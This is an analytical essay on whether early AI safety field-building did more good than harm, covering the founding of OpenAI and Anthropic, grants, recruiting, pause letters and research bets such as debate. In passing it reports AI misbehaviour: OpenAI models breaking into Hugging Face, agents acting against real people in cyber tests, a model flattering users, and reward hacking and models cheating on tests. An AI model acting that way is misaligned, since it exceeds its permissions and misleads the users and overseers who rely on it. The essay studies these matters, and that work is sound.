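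Anthropic probably didn't need investors who feared AI. Its founders included people who had built GPT-3, and other new language model companies, such as Cohere and Inflection, were raising money from ordinary investors at about the same time. Without their own fears, though, most of the founders might have stayed at OpenAI and improved its models instead, so Anthropic's founding may have done little to speed up AI at first. It released Claude to the public in March 2023, after ChatGPT had started the boom. Any acceleration came mostly later, when OpenAI and Google had another strong competitor.

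The later foundings also depended on the earlier ones. OpenAI's founders were reacting to Google's purchase of DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Without the 2010 meeting with Thiel, DeepMind might have been too small in 2014 for Google to buy it or for Musk to fear it.

### "Stop participating in it"

Landau-Taylor argues that the people he calls "AI Doomers" caused what they wanted to prevent. In his account, they inspired software entrepreneurs to build superhuman AI by spreading the belief that it was achievable and immensely powerful, and then supplied money and recruits. He says he raised this risk in 2013, when he asked a couple of Rationalist leaders, including the head of MIRI, whether their campaign might inspire people to speed up the research. Both said this was entirely plausible, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the risk. He expects the same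 mistake with governments, because he thinks officials who become convinced that AI is supremely powerful will develop it for the military instead of stopping it.

Torres goes further and argues that without the doomers "there probably wouldn't be an AGI race right now at all". Torres says the doomers believed somebody would build AGI anyway and considered themselves the best people to do it. They now want governments to turn to them for advice, which Torres compares to drilling a hole in a boat and then asking to be made captain. Torres also borrows Noam Chomsky's line about American foreign policy that the easy way to reduce terror is to "stop participating in it".

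The best reply to Torres's strongest claim is that a race had started without the people warning about AI. By 2016 Facebook was offering AI researchers around a million dollars a year, and in 2017 Sutskever guessed that Google Brain, one of Google's research groups, had about 100,000 graphics processors. These companies wanted better products and didn't need Yudkowsky to tell them that AI was valuable. Torres could answer that they were racing towards better advertising and image recognition, and that only believers in AGI were trying to build it. That is partly right, but companies that sell useful AI have an incentive to make it more general, so they would probably have ended up racing to build AGI too.

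Another reply is that the people who gave the warnings are not to blame for founders who ignored half of what they said. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued that AI would be powerful and very hard to control, and Musk and Altman responded by founding OpenAI to build it. Within a week of OpenAI's launch, the blogger Scott Alexander, whose readers overlap with LessWrong's, published a post arguing that its plan to share AI openly could be dangerous. When someone sent the post to Musk, Sutskever replied that OpenAI would become less open as it got closer to building AI.

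This reply works well for Yudkowsky and Bostrom, but poorly for Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, who knew the danger and funded the companies anyway. Their defence is that if somebody is going to build powerful AI, it is better that the builders take the danger seriously and listen to people who worry about it. But each new company can use that argument against the last. OpenAI's founders didn't trust DeepMind, and in 2023 Musk started xAI to compete with OpenAI. Believing that the race is inevitable can justify adding another competitor every time, which makes the race harder to stop.

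Landau-Taylor's own position weakens his criticism. He sees no good reason to think superhuman AI is coming soon, and says that if it were, he would want it sooner, before American institutions decay further. Given these views, he should think the acceleration did little harm. He argues that the doomers failed by their own standards, and he is largely right about the recruiting and the funding. His story about 2013 is harder to rely on because it is one person's memory of private conversations.

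### How much earlier did language models arrive?

Much of what made language models possible had nothing to do with warnings about AI. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network trained on two gaming chips. That result persuaded the industry to take deep learning (training networks with many layers) seriously. Google hired all three within months, and its researchers published the transformer in 2017. Chipmakers were also improving their products every year for customers who didn't know about AI alignment.

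In July 2017, Sutskever told Musk that hardware determines how fast AI advances, and that with enough of it "the right algorithms will be found". If he was right, Google, which had more than 150 times as many processors as OpenAI, would soon have built large language models itself.

But DeepMind fell behind for a while despite having the processors. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, this was because Hassabis and his colleagues dismissed OpenAI's work as brute force, and DeepMind underestimated around 2019 how much models improve with scale.

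Other companies' models at the time give a rough idea of how long they would have taken to match GPT-3. Nvidia announced a language model with 8.3 billion parameters in August 2019, and Microsoft announced one with 17 billion in February 2020, so the largest had doubled in size in six months. At that rate, someone would have matched GPT-3's 175 billion parameters in October 2021, about 17 months after GPT-3 came out in May 2020. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and Nvidia had enlarged the design of OpenAI's GPT-2, so the trend might have started later without OpenAI. On the other hand, Google might have scaled up its models sooner if Sutskever had not left to help found OpenAI.

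Altman also thought rivals were close by the time of ChatGPT. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, quoted by Willison (2026), he wanted to release a model about as good as GPT-3 that could run on a home computer, "before Stability or someone else does". (Stability AI was best known for generating images.) But by then anyone could learn from OpenAI's published papers, so the email is weak evidence of what rivals would have done on their own. Altman added that the release would make it harder for new efforts to get funding, so OpenAI was trying to hold some competitors back.

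To turn all this into an estimate, we can multiply three guesses:

speed-up = chance that no similar company would have existed × delay before someone else scaled up × share of that delay that remains today

The last factor accounts for the better chips a late starter would have had, which could have let it catch up faster. For example, a two-year delay in GPT-3 might have delayed today's models by only one year.

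| Guess | Low | Middle | High | Speed-up if only this guess changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that no similar company would have existed without the warnings | 50% | 70% | 90% | 6 to 11 months |
| Delay before someone else scaled up | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years | 4 to 17 months |
| Share of the delay that remains today | 30% | 50% | 80% | 5 to 13 months |

The middle guesses give 0.7 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.7 years, or about eight months. The lowest guesses give two months, and the highest give nearly three years.

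The delay before someone else scaled up matters most. We get a one-year delay by assuming that Google, Microsoft or Nvidia would have carried on much as they were in early 2020, and a four-year delay by assuming that nobody would have scaled up until 2024. The second assumption is hard to believe because scaling up kept getting cheaper. One estimate is that better methods halve the computation needed every nine months. At that rate, training a model as good as GPT-3 would have taken about a fortieth as much computation by 2024. OpenAI and DeepMind invented some of those methods, so progress would have been slower without them. But even at half that rate, the computation needed would have fallen more than sixfold by 2024, and a university or a small start-up might have tried it by then.

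## Has early field-building done more good than harm?

Early field-building has probably done somewhat more good than harm, because many of the people who now study, test and try to restrain advanced AI came to that work through it. This verdict could easily be wrong, because it depends on how much the companies that early warnings helped to create have shortened the time to prepare for advanced AI, and on which years were lost.

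### The first grants

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, then run entirely by volunteers, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Elon Musk took part and then gave $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, a gift announced that month by CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre he advised. Nearly 300 teams applied for grants and 37 got them. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* puts the total awarded at $6.5 million.

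Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 and described the programme as the first to explicitly fund mainstream academic work on the subject. Stuart Russell, Owain Evans and Paul Christiano each won grants to study how machines could learn what people value. Others went to MIRI, for simple models of an AI system that doesn't resist correction, and to projects on jobs and autonomous weapons.

Open Philanthropy reviewed the results two years later. Its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) lists 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy thought that eight grants went to people in effective altruism who would probably have done similar work regardless, and that at least some of the six policy projects would probably have gone ahead too. Nine other projects, about a quarter of the 37, looked promising and unlikely to have happened without the programme,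 though Open Philanthropy had low confidence in this assessment. It had also begun to worry that some researchers were relabelling work they already planned to do.

The programme's indirect effects may have been larger. An official at the National Science Foundation contacted Russell partly because of an open letter from the institute, and Russell pushed for wording similar to the letter's in one of the foundation's calls for research. Open Philanthropy also wondered whether the publicity had helped to prompt DARPA's programme on explainable AI, though it had no specific evidence of this. If so, the safety community helped to create one of the better examples of outside demand for interpretability.

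People from the same small circle also founded competing AI companies. Musk co-founded OpenAI eleven months after paying for the grants, and Dario Amodei, who helped choose among the proposals, later co-founded Anthropic.

### Where the early recruits went

The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimates in *AI safety fieldbuilding* that the number of people working full time on reducing the risks of advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to more than a thousand by 2025. Some of the people who started early became very influential.

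| Person | Around 2015 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Reviewer for the first grants | Chief executive of Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | Grant recipient | Worked on RLHF; head of safety at the American government's institute |
| Chris Olah | Researcher at Google | Co-founder of Anthropic, where he leads interpretability research |
| Amanda Askell | Doctoral student in philosophy | Shapes Claude's character at Anthropic |
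| Buck Shlegeris | Software engineer at PayPal | Chief executive of Redwood Research |
| Marius Hobbhahn | New student who got a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week | Founder of Apollo Research |

These are only the successes. Half of these people went to Anthropic, so anyone who thinks Anthropic is harmful has to count much of the recruiting as harmful too.

The best data on what brought people into the field come from a 2023 survey described in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026). A team at Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or might soon, to name the four biggest influences on their careers. Sixty per cent named a programme or organisation that the team was funding. A quarter named a university group, 11% Yudkowsky's writing and 4% Bostrom's. Bergal warns that the team found some respondents through the organisations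 it was assessing, and that respondents knew who was asking. The answers also mostly reflect recruiting from 2020 to 2022, which early field-builders made possible but mostly didn't do themselves.

Someone whose career was influenced by field-building might have had the same career without it. Catherine Brewer, who now makes grants in AI governance, guessed that having friends at Oxford who already worried about AI sped her up by about six months. Hobbhahn, however, told Bergal that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist" without the MATS training programme. Neel Nanda nearly took a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but decided instead to spend a year on safety internships.

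### From one sentence to a request for limits

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* presents the statement as a forerunner of a much stronger one from the Future of Life Institute in October 2025. The later statement, signed by more than 50,000 people, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

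Field-builders deserve only part of the credit for the public warnings about AI in 2023. Hinton had changed his mind about the danger largely because he saw language models improve, and he would probably have spoken out anyway. The safety community contributed an organisation that was ready with a one-sentence statement rivals could all sign.

By 2026, people inside AI companies were asking for limits. In June, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026)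 stresses that they wanted the option of slowing down and were not yet asking anyone to do so.

Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces a count of who had signed by that evening, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatories | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

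Amodei, Olah and Jan Leike signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic, the company with the closest ties to the safety community, had three times OpenAI's share and five times Google's. We would expect this if early recruiting had made a difference, although the organisers may simply have had more friends at Anthropic.

Amodei (2026) went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed outside evaluators with employee-like access to every leading company, joint limits on the pace of progress among companies in democracies, and then an attempt to coordinate with China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law that would include limits on how fast AI systems build their own successors. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the essay also disclosed a delay in Anthropic's own training.

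Another possible explanation is that people were reacting to OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, a week before the employees' letter, and Amodei gives it as one of two reasons for his change of mind. But Anthropic had already called for a pause mechanism in June, so the news can't explain that. Most likely the incidents determined the timing, and earlier recruiting helped determine how many senior people were ready to respond.

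So far these are mostly requests. In a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI laws urged the companies to slow down together. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

### The case that it did good

Supporters argue that without early field-building, very few people would have known what to do when capable models arrived. Britain could set up a testing institute within months of ChatGPT because people like Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung had already spent years on the problem. Bergal thinks the benefits have substantially outweighed the harms, even counting Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud.

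Bergal's job is to fund such work, and Bergal's team also funds 80,000 Hours, which agrees. A commenter on Bergal's essay points out that many newcomers do useful work in less than a year, which also weakens the argument a little. If so, a government could have started recruiting after ChatGPT and still had plenty of junior staff by 2026. But it would have had much more trouble finding people with ten years' experience to lead and teach them, and early field-building supplied those people.

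### The case that it did harm

Critics reply that the same effort created competitors and then gave them moral cover. Scott Alexander's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* compares the situation to one in which oil companies and environmental campaigners belong to the same friendly community. It also describes, as speculation, an early hope that DeepMind would gather the best researchers under careful leaders who could take their time checking things, but OpenAI and Anthropic ended any chance of that.

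The charge of moral cover is that a reputation for caution helps a company do dangerous things. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but says it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei is not worried enough to delay selling shares in Anthropic to the public. Karpf thinks Amodei's proposals all suit Anthropic, and compares evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. New York Assemblymember Alex Bores pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat bills requiring outside audits while its leaders were warning of danger.

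Amodei's November essay contains some evidence for the critics. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Rivals then become interested in the practice, and Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". It may well improve safety across the industry. But Anthropic's reputation also attracts talented people who help build stronger models, and some of them might otherwise have stayed out of the industry. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

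Field-building may also have done political harm. 80,000 Hours mentions the complaint that field-builders made AI safety look like a liberal cause, which could make it harder for Democrats and Republicans to agree.

### Would the worry have come anyway?

Perhaps field-building made little difference in either direction. Millions of people had seen computers turn on humans in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* before most of today's safety organisations existed. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might take control. Companies have their own reasons to want models that follow instructions, and customers don't like systems that nobody understands. On this view, the 2026 incidents would have frightened people just as much if Yudkowsky and Bostrom had never written about AI.

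This explains well why the public was so ready to worry, but not who did the work. By 2017, films about dangerous computers had been popular for almost fifty years, and Turing's warning was older still, yet only a few dozen people worked on the problem full time. Commercial interest explains more of the work, but mainly the work on faults that customers notice, and not the early tests for self-copying and deception.

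Anyone who thinks films and self-interest would have produced the same concern without the field-builders should also excuse the field-builders from most of the blame for OpenAI, since that concern would presumably have inspired somebody like Musk to start a similar company anyway. But Altman and Musk had both been reading Bostrom before they founded OpenAI, which suggests that early field-building did influence them.

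### How much lost time cancels the gain?

Acceleration costs time to prepare, while field-building increases how much people get done in the time that remains. The simplest way to compare the two is

preparation = useful years × safety work per year

where the useful years run from the first models worth studying to the first extremely dangerous ones. All the numbers in this table are invented. They assume that there would have been four useful years without early field-building, and that field-building raised the amount of work by half.

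| Case | Useful years | Work per year | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early field-building | 4 | 100 | 400 |
| Field-building costs 8 months | 3⅓ | 150 | 500 |
| Field-building costs 16 months | 2⅔ | 150 | 400 |
| Field-building costs 2 years | 2 | 150 | 300 |

The net effect changes sign at a loss of 16 months. The break-even loss equals the number of useful years multiplied by the share of the work that nobody would otherwise have done, which here is four years times one third.

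The Coefficient Giving survey gives a rough idea of the share. If all of the 60% who named a funded programme would have stayed out of the field without it, the share is 60% and the break-even loss is about 29 months. If only one in five of them would have stayed out, the share is 12% and the break-even loss is just under six months. In that case, the estimated eight-month loss from the founding of the three companies would make the whole effort harmful on balance.

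The harm from speeding up AI development also depends on when it happens. Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, OpenAI did limited damage by bringing GPT-3 forward, because the period useful for alignment research would have started and ended sooner but still lasted four years. A race between Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 is much worse, because it shortens that period. By Amodei's reasoning, the most harmful thing Anthropic could do is make its rivals hurry now, and he concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

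The main reason to lean towards a positive verdict is that much of the acceleration from early field-building came when lost time mattered less than it does now, and many of the people it recruited are still working. Evidence that competition from Anthropic has shortened the current period by a year or more would reverse this verdict.

### Why people who agree on the history still disagree

Preparation helps only if developers use it, which depends partly on which company leads. Suppose developers would have used half of the 400 units of work in the first case, or 200. If they also use half of the 500 units in the second case, they use 250, so field-building produces a net gain. But if fiercer competition means they use only 40%, they use 200, the same as in the first case.

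Economists have modelled this effect in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, where companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more companies makes them all put more into speed, which raises the risk. But UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that if one company can convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too. People who trust Anthropic's commitments can therefore see its founding as a way to calm the race, but it has dropped its promise to pause, and people who noticed that will see one more competitor. The model is theoretical, and nobody has measured either effect in the real industry.

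The difficulty of alignment matters even more. If solving it takes 100 units of work, developers would have solved it without early field-building, which only made the benefits and disruption of AI arrive sooner. If it takes 450, alignment is solved in the second case in the table but not in the first, and field-building may have prevented a catastrophe. If it takes 5,000, alignment isn't solved in any of the cases, and acceleration makes the disaster come sooner.

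Amodei believes that careful work can make the risks very small, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says the company does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, and puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Nate Soares of MIRI is more pessimistic, and called the employees' letter "decent by the standards of 2024" but too soft. If Soares is right, extra safety researchers make little difference, and the early effort was worthwhile only if it makes governments more likely to stop AI development in time.

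## Could anyone have predicted which work would matter?

People could have partly predicted which work would matter. Forecasts written between 2016 and 2020 were fairly accurate about which problems AI would cause and which research areas would grow. They were less accurate about timing, and they mostly left out the tests, company policies and legal triggers that developers and governments later adopted.

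### Ten research areas, scored in 2020

In 2020 the AI researcher Andrew Critch published a table that gave ten research areas five scores each, out of 10. One score was for how much new work in the area would help to prevent disasters on the scale of human extinction. Another was for educational value, or how much people worried about such disasters would learn from the area. The other three were for how neglected the area was in 2015 and in 2020, and how neglected Critch expected it to be in 2030. He called the scores entirely subjective.

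| Area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015, 2020 and 2030 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning, which includes RLHF | 1 | 5, 1, 0 | A standard part of training chatbots |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8, 6, 2 | Popular; affects training and misuse monitoring at a few companies |
| Accountability: ways to hold people responsible for what AI systems do | 8 | 8, 7, 5 | California requires incident reports; Illinois will require audits from 2028 |
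| Computational social choice: algorithms for group decisions | 7 | 7, 5, 4 | No obvious part in the new laws or company policies |
| Agent foundations: mathematical theory of reasoning and decisions | 3 | 9, 8, 7 | No known use in frontier models |

Critch's predictions about preference learning were good. He expected it to take off in the 2020s because companies would use it to make products people want. He gave it only 1 for helpfulness because he thought progress in alignment would get powerful systems into use sooner and leave less time to agree on treaties. People made a similar complaint about RLHF after ChatGPT. But whether 1 was the right score depends on RLHF's net effect, which is still disputed.

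He was also right that interpretability would become popular, though partly for the wrong reason. He thought companies would need it to develop products faster, but much of the demand has come from safety researchers inside the companies. His helpfulness score of 8 looks a little high so far, since no finding about a model's internals is known to have changed a release.

On accountability, Critch pointed out that a drug company needs permission to make a virus and must accept outside audits, while almost no rules applied to a company building dangerous AI in private. He wanted rules on private uses of computing as well as on data. Three years later, President Biden's executive order included a computing threshold. But the ideas came mostly from policy researchers and model evaluators, not from the computer scientists whose field Critch was scoring.

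Critch's neglect forecasts are a weak test because he expected all ten areas to be less neglected by 2030, a safe guess for anyone who thought AI would keep growing. His boldest forecasts were four-point falls in neglect for interpretability and for multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several AI systems that interact. The interpretability forecast looks right. The others are hard to check because nobody seems to have counted researchers by area in 2026.

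A bigger problem is that Critch scored only topics that already had groups of people working on them, so the table has no rows for dangerous capability evaluations, company safety frameworks or compute thresholds. A funder who followed the table in 2020 would have supported interpretability but might have turned down the first team to test whether a model could copy itself.

### Three bets with written reasons

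MIRI made agent foundations its main research programme in 2013. A typical problem was how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers and eight outside reviewers assess MIRI's recent results. It concluded that the output was about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if AI transformed the world within 20 years through deep learning.

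That forecast has held up well. Deep learning produced today's frontier models, and their developers don't seem to use agent foundations. The advisers weren't neutral, since they included Christiano, Olah and Amodei, who were all pursuing other approaches, but they did say in advance what would make the work useless.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, though fully funding its growth would have taken about $1.5 million a year. It gave anything at all partly because so few people were working on the problem and partly because MIRI had done good in ways that were hard to predict. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* (2017) records an increase to $3.75 million over three years. The point about unpredictability was a good one, because MIRI later drew public attention that nobody reviewing its mathematics in 2016 was assessing. According to *MIRI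 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), Yudkowsky's 2023 article calling for a halt to AI development was the most-read page on *Time* magazine's website for a week.

MIRI's second research programme, begun in 2017, involved much more engineering. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported limited progress, and Nate Soares wrote in it that the effort had "largely failed". In *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* (2025), an employee giving a personal view calls agent foundations "a slam dunk at the time" because its ideas became basic to discussions of agency. This fits Critch's scores of 8 for educational value and 3 for helpfulness. The employee adds that a research push in 2020 and 2021 was the right bet but produced essentially nothing. The employee also says MIRI has estimated its own chances fairly accurately, but outsiders can't check this without a list of the estimates.

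The second bet was debate between AI systems with a person as judge, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. The hope is that people can recognise a mistake when an opponent points it out, even if they would never have found it themselves. Christiano expected debate to work on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but that model turned out to be about 100 times too small.

A model 100 times larger takes 100 times as much computation to train on the same text, and 10,000 times as much if the amount of text grows in proportion. The computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, so Christiano was roughly three to six years too early.

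Encouraging results had begun to appear by 2024, and more followed in 2026. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reported the result in its title, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that debate made models less likely to exploit flaws in AI feedback. But the second paper leaves tasks that no program can check to future work, though it says this kind of oversight would be most valuable there. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate made human judges more accurate, especially those who had been less confident. With weaker AI models as judges, the effects ranged from clear improvement to lower accuracy. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) calls debate one of the main approaches to supervising systems that people struggle to check. Eight years on, researchers are still studying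 debate, but there is little public sign that any company relies on it.

The third bet was a list of research problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei, Olah, Christiano, Schulman and two others published in 2016, named five ways AI systems might cause accidents. All five have since appeared in some form.

| Problem in 2016 | A later example |
|---|---|
| Side effects: the system does damage that its goal doesn't mention | AI agents in AISI's cyber tests acted against real people and organisations |
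| Reward hacking: it scores well without doing what people wanted | An update to GPT-4o flattered users |
| Scalable oversight: people can't check everything it does | Anthropic needs Claude models to read hundreds of thousands of training transcripts |
| Safe exploration: it does harm while it is still learning | An OpenAI research model gained limited internet access |
| Distributional shift: it meets situations unlike its training | Google DeepMind's misuse probes, when trained on short texts, often failed on long ones |

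This is an impressive list for a paper written before the transformer existed, although the categories are so broad that many faults would fit one of them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the problems with real cases and found aspects of those cases that the categories didn't cover well. The list also covered only accidents, in which a system does something its designer didn't want. It left out people deliberately using AI to make weapons or break into computers, which most company safeguards now aim to prevent. A researcher who chose a problem from the list in 2016 would have chosen a real one, but couldn't have known from the list which solution would work or whether companies would have found it anyway.

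### What safety researchers called mistakes

For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), Euan McLean interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked about the field's biggest mistakes. Nine said the field had relied too much on abstract theory. Eight said it was too insular, and six criticised how it communicated with the public. Five thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad. Four complained that people deferred too much to a few leaders. Three said the field had neglected policy and public opinion for too long, and three thought it was a mistake to campaign for a pause, though another supported one.

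These are minimum counts, because McLean didn't raise every subject with everyone. The sample also wasn't representative. Several people criticised MIRI, but nobody from there was available to interview, and everyone interviewed already took the risk of extinction at least somewhat seriously.

The most common complaint, which is about theory, also relies partly on hindsight. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI by arguing that researchers once had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on, so theory was the best they could do. He is partly right, but Christiano's team was already running experiments with simulated robots in 2017, and Irving's team was training GPT-2 on human choices by 2019. Some of this work turned out to be useful even though the models were weak.

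### Right about AI, but with what effect?

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews went to an effective altruism conference and was surprised by how much people talked about AI. He wrote in Vox that a movement able to help the world's poorest people risked being distracted by a technology that did not exist. In 2026 Matthews, who now works for Coefficient Giving, wrote that he had plainly been wrong. People he met at the conference, including Olah, Askell and Shlegeris, had bet their careers on AI becoming enormously important, and it did. He now takes the movement's wilder predictions much more seriously.

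The admission is good evidence that these people foresaw how important AI would become. As a reader pointed out in reply, it is much weaker evidence that they made AI safer. The three people Matthews names are also among the most successful of those who acted on that prediction. Others who were equally right about AI spent years on research that nobody uses.

People can foresee that AI will matter without knowing which research to do. Yudkowsky worried about AI before almost anyone else, but according to a review quoted in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, he was highly sceptical of neural networks for years. A MIRI employee replies that the type of AI never mattered to the argument that it would be dangerous. Even if that is true, the type of AI matters a lot to someone choosing a research programme, as Open Philanthropy's advisers had warned.

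### Leó Szilárd and the search for other early warnings

The physicist Leó Szilárd is the best-known example of someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and tried to do something about it. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) describes how he patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, eleven years before the first atomic bomb and before anyone had discovered fission. The British War Office refused to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed in 1936.

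Szilárd's predictions were excellent, but his actions had mixed results. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises Katja Grace's study of both. It isn't clear whether Szilárd wanted his patent to hide the idea or to get the military interested, and the patent did neither. He later persuaded many physicists not to publish sensitive results, until Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused and published a paper that led several countries to start weapons programmes. The secrecy probably slowed Germany somewhat, but Germany was far behind for other reasons.

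In 1939 Szilárd and Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb and suggested that America pursue one. According to Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, their letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project. Grace agrees that it led to a government committee on uranium, but found that the committee apparently did not cause the later acceleration of the American programme. The two accounts differ on whether the letter caused the later work or merely came before it, and many accounts of AI safety differ in the same way. Altman reasoned much as the letter did when OpenAI was founded, thinking it would be good for someone other than Google to build advanced AI first.

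AI Impacts, a research group, looked for more cases like this. For AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), one researcher spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads and gave them scores from 0 to 10 on seven criteria. The composite score was a weighted average, with these weights:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| How many years ahead people acted | 20 |
| How little feedback they got while working on a solution | 10 |
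| How complex a prediction the solution needed | 5 |
| How new the threat was | 3 |
| How severe it was | 2 |
| How little other scientists worried about it | 2 |
| How specific the solution was to the threat | 2 |

The first two criteria make up 30 of the 44 points of weight, or about 68%. Szilárd's case, included for comparison, scored 7.24, and no other case scored higher. The closest was Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning about antibiotic resistance, at 7.11. The average was 5.6. The researcher found no clear new examples of the kind AI Impacts was looking for, but thought six cases deserved more study.

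The score measures how closely a case resembles work on AI risk, not whether the action succeeded, so the survey can't show that early action usually fails. It suggests that clear examples are rare, or at least hard to find in 10 to 20 hours. The scores are rough, and more than half the cases had a high estimate above the best guess for Szilárd's case.

The most useful finding is that even people preparing for rare disasters usually had feedback to learn from, such as earlier hurricanes before Katrina. AI Impacts suggested that either feedback is common and AI researchers will get it too, or AI is unusual in lacking it. Since 2020, the first explanation has looked better for ordinary faults, because researchers have learned a lot from chatbots that flatter users and models that cheat on tests. The second could still be true of a system able to overpower its makers, since nobody would get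 a second attempt.

### Four rules of thumb

People often draw practical rules from this history. Each rule explains some of the successes, but a funder who had followed any one of them strictly would have missed something important or paid for something useless.

A funder who chose neglected work would have supported interpretability in 2015 and tests for self-replication in 2022, when few people outside the safety community were interested in either. The same funder would also have supported agent foundations, the most neglected area in Critch's table. Contributions to a neglected area are harder to replace, but they aren't necessarily useful. Others may not have noticed the area, or they may have looked and found little there.

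One possible rule is to build what developers can use immediately. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind adopted a similar policy for interpretability. The rule would have favored RLHF and misuse probes and counted against agent foundations. Applied strictly, it would also have ruled out Olah's early research on image networks, which had no obvious users. It would have excluded debate in 2018, though debate might qualify in a few years.

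Placing people where decisions are made makes policy more likely to change, but in whichever direction those people prefer. CSET set out to prepare people for government and soon had several in the White House, where they pursued the kind of technological lead that their funder had been wary of. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI came with a board seat, but OpenAI still set up a for-profit arm two years later. Richard Ngo told McLean that the safety community's habit of seeking influence had made many outsiders distrust it.

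Acting before a policy opening perhaps has the best record. White House staff had a plan for chip controls months before the crisis over Taiwan, and evaluators had tested GPT-4 before Britain decided to host a summit. In 2020, Critch gave a good reason to act early, which is that companies can more easily dismiss a demand as impossible when the methods for meeting it are still ten years away. But preparation doesn't overcome political opposition, as California lawmakers found in 2024 when they had SB 1047 ready and the governor vetoed it. Szilárd's patent shows that people can also be ready for an opening but have nothing useful to offer.

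### Why the most useful work is the easiest to replace

The first two rules pull against each other. A method that helps companies sell a product will probably get used, but for the same reason somebody else will probably invent it. A method with no customers may have no rivals, and nobody may ever use it. A rough way to compare them is

expected credit = chance of uptake × years until someone else would have done it × benefit per year

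Suppose, with invented numbers, that a commercial method has a 90% chance of uptake and would otherwise have arrived a year later. Its expected benefit is 0.9 years. A method without a market has a 15% chance of uptake, but nobody else would have developed it for eight years, so its expected benefit is 1.2 years, which is slightly better. If its chance of uptake is really 5%, its expected benefit is only 0.4 years, less than half that of the commercial method. The two methods are equal at about 11%, and hardly anyone starting a new line of research can tell a 5% chance from a 15% chance.

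The commercial method may also speed up AI development, which this formula leaves out. If the speedup does more harm than the method prevents, the method's benefit per year is negative, and wider use makes matters worse.

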